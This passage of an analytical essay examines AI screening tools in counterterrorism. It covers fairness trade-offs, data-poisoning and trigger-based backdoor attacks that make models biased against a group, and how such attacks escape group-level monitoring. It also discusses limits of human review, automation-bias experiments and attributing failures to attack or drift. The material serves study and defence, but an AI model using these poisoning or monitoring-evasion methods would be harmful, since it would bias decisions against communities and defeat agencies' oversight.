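Random selection can also serve both aims. In 1997 a White House commission recommended randomly searching some passengers who did not fit the profile, so that no group would feel singled out. Apart from the basic check, those searches also became the system's main protection against an attacker whom the profile missed.

The two aims conflict when an agency tries to make miss rates equal. Suppose a text tool wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in every language, but catches 90% of threats in English and 60% in another language. The agency could lower the threshold for the second language until the tool catches 90% there too, but this might raise its false positive rate to 6%. Among 50,000 harmless messages in that language, false flags would rise from 500 to 3,000. The change would remove the predictable weakness, but harmless speakers of that language would have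 their messages flagged at six times the English rate. Keeping the false positive rates equal would leave the weakness in place.

Better training data could reduce both errors. But the agency would need more examples in the second language, and collecting them might mean more surveillance of the people who speak it. Paying fluent speakers to write examples would be less intrusive, though invented threats may not resemble real ones closely enough.

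Openness also conflicts with security. A traveller stopped on every trip can reasonably expect an explanation and the correction of any mistakes, and the public has an interest in knowing whether a tool treats groups differently. But a table of miss rates by group would show an adversary where the tool is weakest. An agency could publish its false positive rates, which mainly concern the treatment of harmless people, and give the miss rates only to inspectors with security clearance. It could also correct a traveller's record without disclosing how the tool uses it. However, false positive rates can hint at miss rates, because a group that the tool rarely flags by mistake may also be one in which it misses more threats.

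## Making a system biased on purpose

An attack on fairness is data poisoning that aims to make a model's errors more unequal between groups. The adversary can widen the gap between two groups by harming one or favouring the other. Subpopulation poisoning also singles out a group, but it only needs to make the model get that group wrong.

A tool that wrongly flags 3% of one community and 1% of everyone else may have inherited this bias from years of uneven searches, or learned it from false records that an adversary added last month. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) shows how easily bias arises without sabotage. The study asked 11 language models to rate the urgency of emergency calls, using paired versions of each scenario that differed in a person's religious appearance, gender or race. In six of the 15 pairs, all describing violence in progress,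 the ratings hardly differed. The bias was concentrated in scenarios with no sign of a threat, like most of the cases that a screening tool examines.

Planting a bias also differs from using an existing one because the attacker has to reach the training process. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) used existing bias to turn a filter for indecent images into a program that sorts faces by demographic group, only by altering the pictures they sent to it.

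### The objective

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, start from the usual two-level problem of data poisoning, with false records P and trained weights θ*, and change only the adversary's aim. In simplified symbols, it is to:

choose P to maximise Σ ℓ(h, good, θ*) + (H/F) Σ ℓ(f, bad, θ*)

The first sum covers the H members of the group the adversary wants to harm, and the second covers the F members of the group it wants to favour. All are genuine cases kept out of training. ℓ is the gap between the model's score and the answer in the brackets, which is "good" for everyone in the harmed group and "bad" for everyone in the favoured group, regardless of the correct answer. The total is therefore largest when the model gives bad outcomes to the first group and good ones to the second. The factor H/F gives the two groups equal weight.

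This sum is a convenient substitute for a ratio called disparate impact:

disparate impact = share of the harmed group with a good outcome / share of the favoured group with a good outcome

US employment regulators treat it as a warning sign when the rate of good outcomes for one group, divided by the rate for another, is below 0.8. That rule would be nearly useless for a screening tool, where the good outcome is not being flagged. If the tool flags 3% of one group and 1% of the other, the ratio is 0.97/0.99, or 0.98, which looks almost perfectly fair even though the first group is flagged three times as often. An agency needs to compare the false positive rates directly.

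### What Solans and colleagues found

The first experiment used ten artificial datasets of 2,000 cases each, with different amounts of disparity already present, and averaged ten runs of the attack on each. The poisoned models were more unequal than the clean ones in every dataset and moderately less accurate. The increase in inequality was larger where the clean data already contained more disparity.

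After the attack, members of the harmed group who deserved a good outcome were denied it less often. Inequality still grew because the model gave even more undeserved good outcomes to the favoured group. In a counterterrorism tool, those undeserved outcomes would be missed threats, so an attack could make the tool more unequal without causing any extra false alarms in the harmed group.

The second experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether police would rearrest each person within two years. Here the attack generally increased both kinds of error, wrongly denying good outcomes to one group and wrongly granting them to the other. An ordinary poisoning attack meant to reduce accuracy changed fairness much less. Solans and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in charts.

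The attack also worked when the attacker had neither the model nor its training data, only a separate sample from the same source. However, it became erratic once false records exceeded about 20%, and accuracy then fell so sharply that a defender could easily notice. False records designed for one simple model also had less effect on decision trees and random forests, the type of model that Skynet's analysts preferred.

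### What later work confirmed and limited

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, showed that false training records can make decision trees biased. They compared the catch rates and false positive rates for men and women, and measured bias as the larger of the two gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1. With as many false records as clean ones, their attack widened the gap on decision trees by 0.73 to 0.78, but the trees' accuracy fell by 21 to 31 percentage points. Across the four kinds of model they tested, accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points, and most agencies would presumably reject a model that had become much worse.

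An attacker who takes part in the training can be more discreet. In federated learning, several organisations, such as banks, train a shared model without exchanging their records. Each trains on its own data and sends its weight changes to a server, which combines them. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025), one participant sends a deliberately biased update. In a test on census data, the model was already very unequal before the attack, with a difference of 37 percentage points between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. One attacker increased the difference by only about a fifth, to 44 points, while accuracy rose slightly, from 71% to 72%. Two attackers increased the difference to 50 points. FairTrade, a scheme that balances fairness against accuracy during training, kept it below 5 points with one attacker.

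*Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving biased participants less influence. Each participant reports the gap F between two groups' catch rates in its own model, and the server weights its update in proportion to η − F, where η is slightly above 1. Suppose two honest banks report gaps of 0.1, an attacker reports 0.6, and η is 1.01. The weights are 0.91, 0.91 and 0.41, so the attacker's share of the influence falls from 33% to 18%. If the honest banks' models also have gaps of 0.6, the attacker's share stays at 33%. The scheme also relies on the attacker reporting its own bias truthfully, which someone willing to corrupt a model has little reason to do.

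Efforts to make a model fair can help an attacker. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) found that models required to equalise errors between groups were easier to poison, and that the strictest requirement led to the largest loss of accuracy under attack. Such training can give a small group as much total weight as a large one. If one group has 1,000 records and another has 99,000, each record in the small group, including any false one, then counts 99 times as much as a record in the large group. *FairMean* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studied a related problem in shared training, where fairness means serving every participant well. Methods that favour the participants whose data the model fits worst also favour those with poisoned labels, so *FairMean* caps the extra weight.

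An attacker can also build a model whose bias is largely absent until a trigger appears in the input. According to *BadFair* (2024), ordinary backdoors have little effect on fairness because they change the answer for every group alike, so an attacker has to tie the trigger to one group. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) did this in models that process both images and text. On a set of medical images, the accuracy gap between groups was below 1.5 percentage points on ordinary inputs and above 27 points when the trigger was present, even after two further rounds of training on other tasks. The attacker in this test supplied the original model and controlled how it was trained.

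*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes models that became biased against a group after training on stories or computer code that never mentioned that group. Searching the training data for insults or group names would not have found the cause.

These experiments show that such attacks are possible under the conditions tested, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked an agency's tool in this way. Researchers corrupted their own copies of models, mostly using public census, credit, court or medical data, and knew which records or updates were false.

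### Two thousand more wrong flags

Suppose a tool screens ten million people, nearly all harmless, and wrongly flags 1% of them. An attack then raises the false positive rate to 3% in one community of 100,000 and changes nothing else.

| | People | Wrong flags before | Wrong flags after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community | 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,900,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
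| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 102,000 |

Two thousand more people are wrongly flagged, and overall accuracy falls from about 99% to 98.98%. Chance alone would rarely produce a change of that size among ten million people, but a holiday season or a new airline route easily could, so an official watching only the total would have little reason to investigate. If the attack also reduced the false positive rate for everyone else from 1% to 0.98%, the total would rise by only 20, to 100,020.

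### Would a terrorist group gain from it?

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an adversary might make a government agency's model appear unfair to damage its credibility. A terrorist group might also have aims beyond this.

In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter describe a strategy they call provocation. A group attacks to draw the government into indiscriminate violence, which radicalises the population and increases support for the group. A corrupted tool might, in theory, lead the government to overreact without an attack. The group would have to shift the tool's errors onto a community, officials would have to act on those errors, the community would have to notice, and its resentment would have to benefit the group.

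Poisoning can shift a model's errors on public datasets, but an outsider would have to get enough suitable records into an agency's training data. The errors would also have to be ones that provoke the disadvantaged group. In the artificial datasets of Solans and colleagues, inequality grew mainly because members of the favoured group received good outcomes they did not deserve, which would not provoke anyone in the other group.

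Whether officials act depends on what a flag leads to. Three thousand brief passport checks are a nuisance, but raiding that many homes could cause a political crisis. Provocation theory concerns responses like the raids, and an agency that raids homes based on a score alone has a serious problem even without an attacker.

The community would probably notice harsh treatment, but might not notice that it had become more common. Assuming the flags are unrelated, someone who knows 50 members has about a 40% chance of knowing at least one who was wrongly flagged if 1% of members are, and about a 78% chance if 3% are. People would hear more stories, but few could tell that the rate had tripled or that other communities' rates had not.

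The evidence that resentment helps terrorists is mixed. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte, 2009) examined six British measures from 1969 to 1992 and found more support for backlash than for deterrence. The risk of new attacks clearly fell after only one of them, a large military operation in 1972. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Jason Lyall, 2009) compared Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Both studies concern measures far harsher than a wrong flag at a border, so neither shows what 2,000 more wrong flags would do.

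A loss of cooperation seems more likely than a wave of recruits. *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing* (Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq, 2010) surveyed Muslim Americans in New York and found that people who thought the police acted fairly were more willing to help them and to report possible threats. A survey cannot prove that unfair flags would reduce tips, but the police would lose information that no screening tool can replace if a community stopped calling them. Angry people may also turn to courts, journalists or political parties instead of a violent group.

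A group could therefore provoke a government by corrupting its tool, but this seems a poor plan because a bomb is quicker and more reliable. A group that only wants to discredit an agency can publicise a bias the tool already has. Planting a bias would help only if the tool were not already biased enough to cause a scandal.

### Monitoring by group, and when the data is missing

Error rates for each group make the attack in the example easy to detect. With a false positive rate of 1%, the community should have about 1,000 wrong flags, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 60, so 3,000 is far outside the expected range. Even a random sample of 1,000 harmless members would probably be enough, because it would contain about 30 wrong flags instead of about 10. Monitoring works less well for very small groups. Among 200 people, the same change means six wrong flags instead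 of two, and a count that high would occur by chance about once in 60 checks.

An agency can calculate these rates only if it knows who belongs to which group, and often it does not. A passport gives a nationality but not a religion, and an anonymous tip may give neither. European Union law prohibits most organisations from processing data on ethnic origin or religious belief unless an exception applies, and allows police to do so only where strictly necessary. These limits protect people from the same agencies that would monitor the rates. A community that already feels watched may reasonably object to a government list of its members, even one meant to protect them.

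Agencies can use surnames or neighbourhoods to estimate who belongs to a religious or ethnic community, but mistakes in the estimate hide part of the gap in false positive rates. Suppose only half of the people an agency identifies as members by surname really are members. If the false positive rate is 3% for members and 1% for everyone else, the agency will measure 2% for the community, and the gap will look half its real size. An independent statistics office could match the flags to census records and return only the rates, so that the agency never sees anyone's religion or ethnicity. This would still require a legal basis and a census that records religion or ethnicity.

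Paired tests, like those in the police-dispatch study, need no data about real people's backgrounds. They suit tools that read text or pictures but are harder to use with travel or payment records, where no single entry states a person's group and the bias may depend on a combination of routes, dates and amounts.

Even complete data on each group would not reveal some planted biases. The bias that Luo and Shu hid behind a trigger would show up in monitoring only if the monitored cases contained the trigger. Two groups can also have equal error rates but unequal chances of correcting a bad result. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied poisoning that increases how much people must change to turn a refusal into an approval, either for everyone or for one group, while trying to keep the model accurate. A tool poisoned this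 way could wrongly flag two groups of travellers equally often, but members of one would need far more evidence to clear their names. An agency would discover this only if it also compared how long people in each group remained flagged and what they had to do to get the flag removed.

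## Whether human review catches a corrupted recommendation

Poisoning, backdoors and exploitable bias change what a tool recommends, but an official still makes the decision, which agencies present as a safeguard. The FBI says a person assesses every tip, and the Justice Department treats a face match as a lead for officers to corroborate. If a person examines each recommendation and rejects the bad ones, a corrupted tool wastes time but does little other harm.

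To catch a corrupted recommendation, a reviewer must see the case, have evidence that does not depend on the tool, have enough time to examine it, and be willing and able to disagree. If any one of these conditions fails, an attack can get past review.

### Cases that never reach a reviewer

Reviewers usually see only what the tool flags, so they can correct false positives but not misses. If the tool flags a share c of real threats, and reviewers confirm a share h of the threats they see, then:

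share of threats caught = c × h

Reviewers who see only the threats the tool flags cannot catch more than it flags. Suppose there are 100 threats and the tool flags 90. Perfect reviewers confirm all 90. If an attack then reduces the number flagged to 50, perfect reviewers confirm 50 and have no sign that anything has changed. Real reviewers also dismiss some genuine threats. If they confirm nine in ten of the threats flagged, they catch 81 before the attack and 45 after it.

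Human review protects much better against false alarms than against missed threats. If the tool wrongly flags 10,000 people and reviewers clear 95% of them, 500 remain wrongly flagged. Review is therefore a reasonable defence against an adversary who wants innocent people flagged, but it does almost nothing to stop one who wants to avoid being flagged.

Tools that only rank cases are a partial exception. If reviewers eventually read every case, a corrupted low score delays a tip instead of hiding it. The delay can still make the tip useless, as when it warns of an attack the next day and reviewers take three days to reach it.

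### When the analyst and the tool share a source

Reviewers have more independent evidence with some tools than with others. A border officer can question the traveller and inspect the passport. An officer who checks a face match can compare the two photographs, and might well notice that a pair of sunglasses has led the software to name the wrong person. Someone who reviews a tip may have only the text the tool has already scored.

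Checking a tool's claim against open sources does not always reveal that it is false. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems both draw on Wikipedia, scientific papers and open datasets, so a false entry can mislead both. An analyst who doubts the tool's claim may search for it, find the same false page and take it as confirmation.

Suppose the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer with independent evidence overlooks 10% of its errors. Then 1% of all recommendations are wrong and get through. Now suppose a share r of the tool's errors come from sources that the reviewer also trusts, and the reviewer accepts all of those:

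share wrong and accepted = 0.1 × (r + 0.1 × (1 − r))

If r is 0.3, the share rises from 1% to 3.7%. If r is 1, the share is 10%, the same as with no reviewer. An adversary who knows what analysts read can deliberately raise r by planting the falsehood in those sources too.

An analyst and a model can rely on the same source without making the same mistake. Hershkovitz reports that attackers could corrupt up to 6% or 7% of the text in a Wikipedia snapshot, the copy that developers download, by editing pages just before the snapshot is taken. The snapshot keeps the false text after editors correct the live page, so an analyst who reads the live page would rightly disagree with the model.

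Reviewers are most likely to catch an error if they can check the original record instead of reading another summary. A closer look at the report on the Chinese ship exposed the chatbot's mistake only at the last moment.

### Time and floods of alerts

Ten analysts who each work 480 minutes a day can spend 4.8 minutes on each of 1,000 daily alerts. If an adversary sends 1,000 false reports a day and every one raises an alert, the time per alert falls to 2.4 minutes. An analyst may be able to read a message in that time, but is unlikely to have time to telephone a witness or check another database.

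The analysts could spend the full 4.8 minutes on each alert and let a queue build up. Suppose that with some overtime they can handle 1,100 alerts a day. A five-day flood of 2,000 a day leaves 4,500 alerts unread. When the flood stops, 1,000 genuine alerts still arrive each day, so the analysts reduce the backlog by only 100 a day and need 45 working days to clear it. They could read the alerts with the highest scores first, but those scores come from a tool that may be corrupt.

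A flood of messages is at least easier to notice than a few poisoned records. The agency can bring in more staff or group similar messages for one analyst to handle together.

Agencies also reduce the time for review without an adversary's help, because they buy these tools to handle more cases with fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. Some of those 2,000 would presumably have noticed mistakes that 20 people have no time to look for. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), published by the Stockholm institute SIPRI, warns that decision-support systems may shorten the time for decisions, and that an opaque recommendation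 can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

### What journalists and the Israeli military say about Lavender

The most serious public allegation of hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly nominates alleged militants as targets. +972 and Local Call reported on it in April 2024 and shared their account with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). Their report said that early in the war in Gaza, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to check thoroughly why it had chosen a person or examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said reviewers spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to confirm that the target was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024).

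At 20 seconds per case, the ten analysts in the workload example could review 14,400 cases a day. Such a check could catch a record that belonged to a woman, but not one that wrongly named a harmless man.

The Israeli military rejects this description. The Conversation quotes its reply that Lavender is simply a database and that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. The military also told the Guardian that it directs its strikes only at military targets and military operatives.

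Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the military's and the journalists' accounts partly compatible. The most important disagreement is over whether anyone properly vets a target after the machine's initial screening and before the strike team receives it. The military's reply states what analysts must do but does not establish how long they spent doing it. The journalists' sources described their own experience, which may not have been typical of every unit. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

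Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". In a footnote citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were prepared to accept. The footnote relies on one newspaper article, so it does not settle the matter, but if it is right, review can also fail because the rules allow for errors. According to Ynetnews, sources said the military approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample of its predictions showed 90% accuracy. If that means nine in ten of the people it marked were militants, a list of 1,000 names would include 100 people who were not militants. Even a careful reviewer will approve many of them if the rules tolerate that error rate.

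A false nomination planted by an adversary would have gone through the same review as Lavender's ordinary mistakes, though none of these accounts alleges that anybody corrupted the system.

### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers who have time and evidence may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should cast doubt on it. The largest experiment on this in a security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden.

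In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with some background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust the technology but not enough to recognise its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make reviewers more reliant on a tool. However, the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test the effect of training.

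The figures measure reliance rather than error, because about half of the advice was correct. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

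Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimates were 18.2% for the comparison group and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the test three years after the comparison group, when AI was more familiar.

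Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is probably much too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they count 1,592 trials. The 702 participants had five easier rounds each and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would produce only about 1,560 trials in total. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

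Distrust can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If an agency trains reviewers to overrule the tool more often, they will also reject some correct warnings.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, which it is if the tool is uncorrupted. But a tool with a backdoor can pass extensive tests, and a reviewer who trusts it for that reason will be wrong when the trigger appears. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review, which found that people made more automation-bias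 errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A targeted attack leaves the tool accurate on ordinary cases, so reviewers keep trusting it.

Professionals may do better than these experiments suggest. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four that found no bias, and the few that found only weak evidence of it, had experts doing work that resembled their own. But according to the survey, predictions are harder than other tasks and can increase the bias, and much of counterterrorism is prediction.

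### Judging before seeing the score

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before the tool shows its score. They then have to examine the evidence, and the agency learns how often they and the tool disagree. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best designs for reducing automation bias make people verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or demand a lot of thought can increase misplaced trust.

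The two aircraft experiments do not show how much it helps to answer before seeing the advice, because every participant did so. Some still abandoned a correct answer. To measure the benefit, researchers would need a second group that saw the advice first.

In an agency, a reviewer who judges a case before seeing the tool's recommendation may already know what it is. If the queue contains only flagged cases, the reviewer knows that the tool flagged each one as suspicious. Judging first works properly only if the agency mixes in a good number of unflagged cases without identifying them.

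The agency also needs a rule for alerts on which the reviewer and the tool disagree. It could send each one to a second analyst who sees neither answer. If reviewers disagreed with the tool on 80 of 1,000 alerts, the second readings would take 384 minutes at 4.8 minutes each, or most of one analyst's workday.

The design of the review form also affects whether analysts correct the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Many agencies might ask for a written reason only when an analyst overrules the tool, which would make agreeing easier. Asking for a sentence of explanation either way would remove that difference, but it would slow every review.

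### Sampling unflagged cases and planting tests

To find misses, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the cases the tool rejected. The ten analysts might examine 50 of these a day, which would take 240 minutes, or half of one analyst's working day. Over 250 working days, they would examine 12,500.

Like the random checks described earlier, this reveals little about terrorism itself. If a random sample of n cases contains no threats, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 12,500 cases, that upper limit is about 1 in 4,200. Finding no threats in the sample would therefore be compatible with nearly 2,400 missed threats among the 9.9 million unflagged travellers in the earlier example.

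Checking a sample of rejected tips can give analysts warning of an attack. If they check about 50 a day and 2% deserve a follow-up, they will find about one a day. If an attack raises the share to 6%, they will find about three a day, or around 30 over two working weeks instead of ten. The sample has to include rejected cases to reveal misses. Checking a sample of the people a system has flagged, as the military reportedly did with Lavender, can reveal wrong flags but not misses.

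An agency can get around the shortage of real threats by planting cases to which it already knows the answers. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. An agency could plant wrong recommendations to see whether reviewers reject them, and invented threats to see whether the tool flags them. Reviewing twenty planted recommendations a day would take 96 minutes, or 2% of the analysts' time. If reviewers rejected 60 of the 100 planted in a week, their true rejection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%.

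The tests may also improve reviewers' performance, because they would encounter errors more often. But the agency would have to withdraw each invented case before anyone acted on it or used it as training data. The tests cover only the kinds of failure their designers thought of. An invented case without the right trigger will not activate a backdoor, and reviewers who learn to recognise the invented cases may be no better at catching real errors.

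### Practising without the tool

Reviewers can disagree with a tool only if they can still do the work themselves. SIPRI lists the loss of operators' skills among the risks of military AI. Analysts who spend years confirming a tool's choices may lose the ability to make their own, which they will need if the agency stops trusting the tool. Hershkovitz recommends exercises in which the AI's output is plausible but unreliable, to see how analysts and decision-makers respond.

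An agency can't simply return to working by hand. If a tool reduces 50,000 messages a day to 1,000 alerts for ten analysts, those analysts could read only 2% of the messages without it. The agency would need a fallback for them to practise with, such as an older model, a short list of words that flag a message for human reading, or staff borrowed from other units. An older model would be a poor choice if it had been trained on the same corrupted records.

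Practice can also test the tool. One day a month, the analysts could pick out the messages that deserve attention from a random 1,000, while the tool scores the same messages and its scores are hidden from them. Any message the analysts chose and the tool rejected may be a miss that normal review would never have found. This would take about 5% of the analysts' working time, and somebody else would have to handle that day's alerts.

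## Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

An agency that finds missed threats through random samples or practice days knows that its tool is failing, but not why. The cause may be an attack, in which somebody made the tool fail on purpose, for instance by poisoning its training data. It may be a malfunction that nobody intended, such as a programmer's mistake, a broken data feed, or a model that never worked well on cases of that kind. Or it may be drift, in which the tool works as it did when the agency installed it, but the world has changed.

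These failures are defined by their causes because their symptoms can be identical. In the invented tip classifier, a tip that names a time and place, from a caller who knows the person concerned, scores 0.62. A poisoner could train the model to ignore times and places, which would reduce their weight from 2.5 to 0 and the score to 0.12. The score would also fall to 0.12 if a faulty web form dropped the time and place, or if plotters stopped mentioning such details to people who might report them. An official who looks only at the scores cannot tell which of these happened. If the plotters became secretive to get past the software, the change would be evasion rather than drift, but the data would look the same.

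*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar kinds of behaviour become more or less common, from concept drift, in which the behaviours themselves change. A holiday season that doubles the number of tourists causes data drift. Concept drift is harder to notice because the data as a whole can look the same even though the model no longer separates threats from ordinary cases correctly.

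### Does the speed of a failure reveal its cause?

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with the FBI and cybersecurity bodies in four countries, gives the rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack.

The rule has exceptions. An abrupt change can be innocent, and one of the guidance's examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) likewise lists abrupt drift alongside gradual and recurring drift. Attacks can also be gradual. Hershkovitz describes state-sponsored poisoning as patient and persistent, and an attacker who added a few false records before each retraining would cause a gradual decline.

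Suppose 2% of failures are attacks, and that 80% of attacks but only 30% of ordinary failures are abrupt. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an abrupt failure is an attack is:

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The abruptness has more than doubled the chance of an attack, but an ordinary failure is still far more likely.

Software that raises an alarm when data drifts also cannot establish whether a failure was an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested whether such alarms coincided with poisoned records in data from networks of internet-connected devices. When the attacker changed labels, none did. When the attacker added noise at a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of the 24 alarms from one model coincided with a poisoned record, as did one of the two alarms from a model trained to resist attacks. A poisoned record may do its damage some time after it arrives, so a later alarm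 could still be a result of poisoning, but investigators could not use the alarms to find the poisoned records.

There is some reason to suspect an ordinary failure first. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks meant to hide objects from military algorithms and found many of them infeasible in practice, because the attacker would need to know too much or reach the system in an impractical way. Their conclusion is nearly four years old and applies less well to an insider who can already change the labels.

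### Blame between states

Uncertainty about the cause is most dangerous when the suspect is another state. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, found that governments can miscalculate and mistrust each other because it is hard to tell a deliberate attack from the normal malfunction of a fragile model. The risk is greater when it is hard to establish who is responsible. According to RAND, the spread of attack techniques to non-state groups also increases the risk by giving a government more suspects. The study's findings all come from five scenarios, not real crises.

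A government that mistakes a fault for an attack may retaliate against a state that did nothing. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may repair the tool but leave the attacker's access in place. Other governments also have to decide whether to believe its explanation. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Beijing might well have doubted that a chatbot was to blame. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times.

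The published facts about the near-boarding of a Chinese ship favour an accident over an attack. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. But Hindustan Times reports that it was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one, so an outsider would not know whose logs to request.

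The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI does not create vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks. Governments already struggle to attribute ordinary hacking. The paper also argues that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for human error, misperception and miscalculation. This is a serious concern for a system that nominates military targets, but much less so for a police force's queue of tips. RAND recommends that governments set up communication channels with their adversaries and decide on red lines and responses, which would let them ask about a suspicious failure before acting on it.

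### What counting misses can show

An agency might hope to detect an attack by counting the threats its tool misses. Suppose a tool normally misses 10% of threats, and 20 real cases come to light each year. The agency expects two misses a year, but the number will vary by chance. If the tool misses each case with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least k misses is:

P(k or more) = 1 − the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(20, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ

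C(20, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of 20. The table compares ordinary years, when p is 0.1, with years in which an attack has doubled the miss rate to 0.2:

| Number of misses that sets off the alarm | Ordinary years with an alarm | Attacked years with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 79% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 1% | 20% |

An alarm set at four misses fails to go off in about two attacked years in five, and goes off in about one ordinary year in eight. If one year in 20 were an attacked year, only about 19% of alarms would come from attacks. Drift, like an attack, could double the miss rate, so even a rise that was clearly not due to chance would not establish the cause.

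More cases would make an attack easier to detect. Over five years, the agency would have 100 cases and expect ten misses, or 20 if the attack lasted throughout. An alarm set at 15 misses would detect about 92% of such attacks and go off about 7% of the time when there was no attack. But by then, the tool would have been missing twice as many threats as expected for five years.

The calculation also assumes that the agency learns of every miss promptly. A missed threat may come to light only when the person is arrested for something else or carries out an attack, and sometimes it never does. Suppose there are 20 real cases in a year, but the agency learns of half its misses only after the year ends. By the end of an attacked year, it will know of two misses on average, the same as in an ordinary year without delays. The alarm at four will then go off in 13% of attacked years instead of 59%.

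Fraud investigators have a similar problem, because customers may take weeks to report a payment they did not make. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) added artificial drift to a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in receiving the true outcomes. Monitoring indirect signs, such as changes in the inputs, revealed the drift every time the inputs had changed, but not when only the link between inputs and fraud had changed. No method that looks only at inputs can detect that second kind of drift, and fraudsters exploit this by making their payments resemble legitimate ones. Because the drift was artificial, the perfect result for changed inputs may not carry over to messier live data.

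### Evidence that separates the causes

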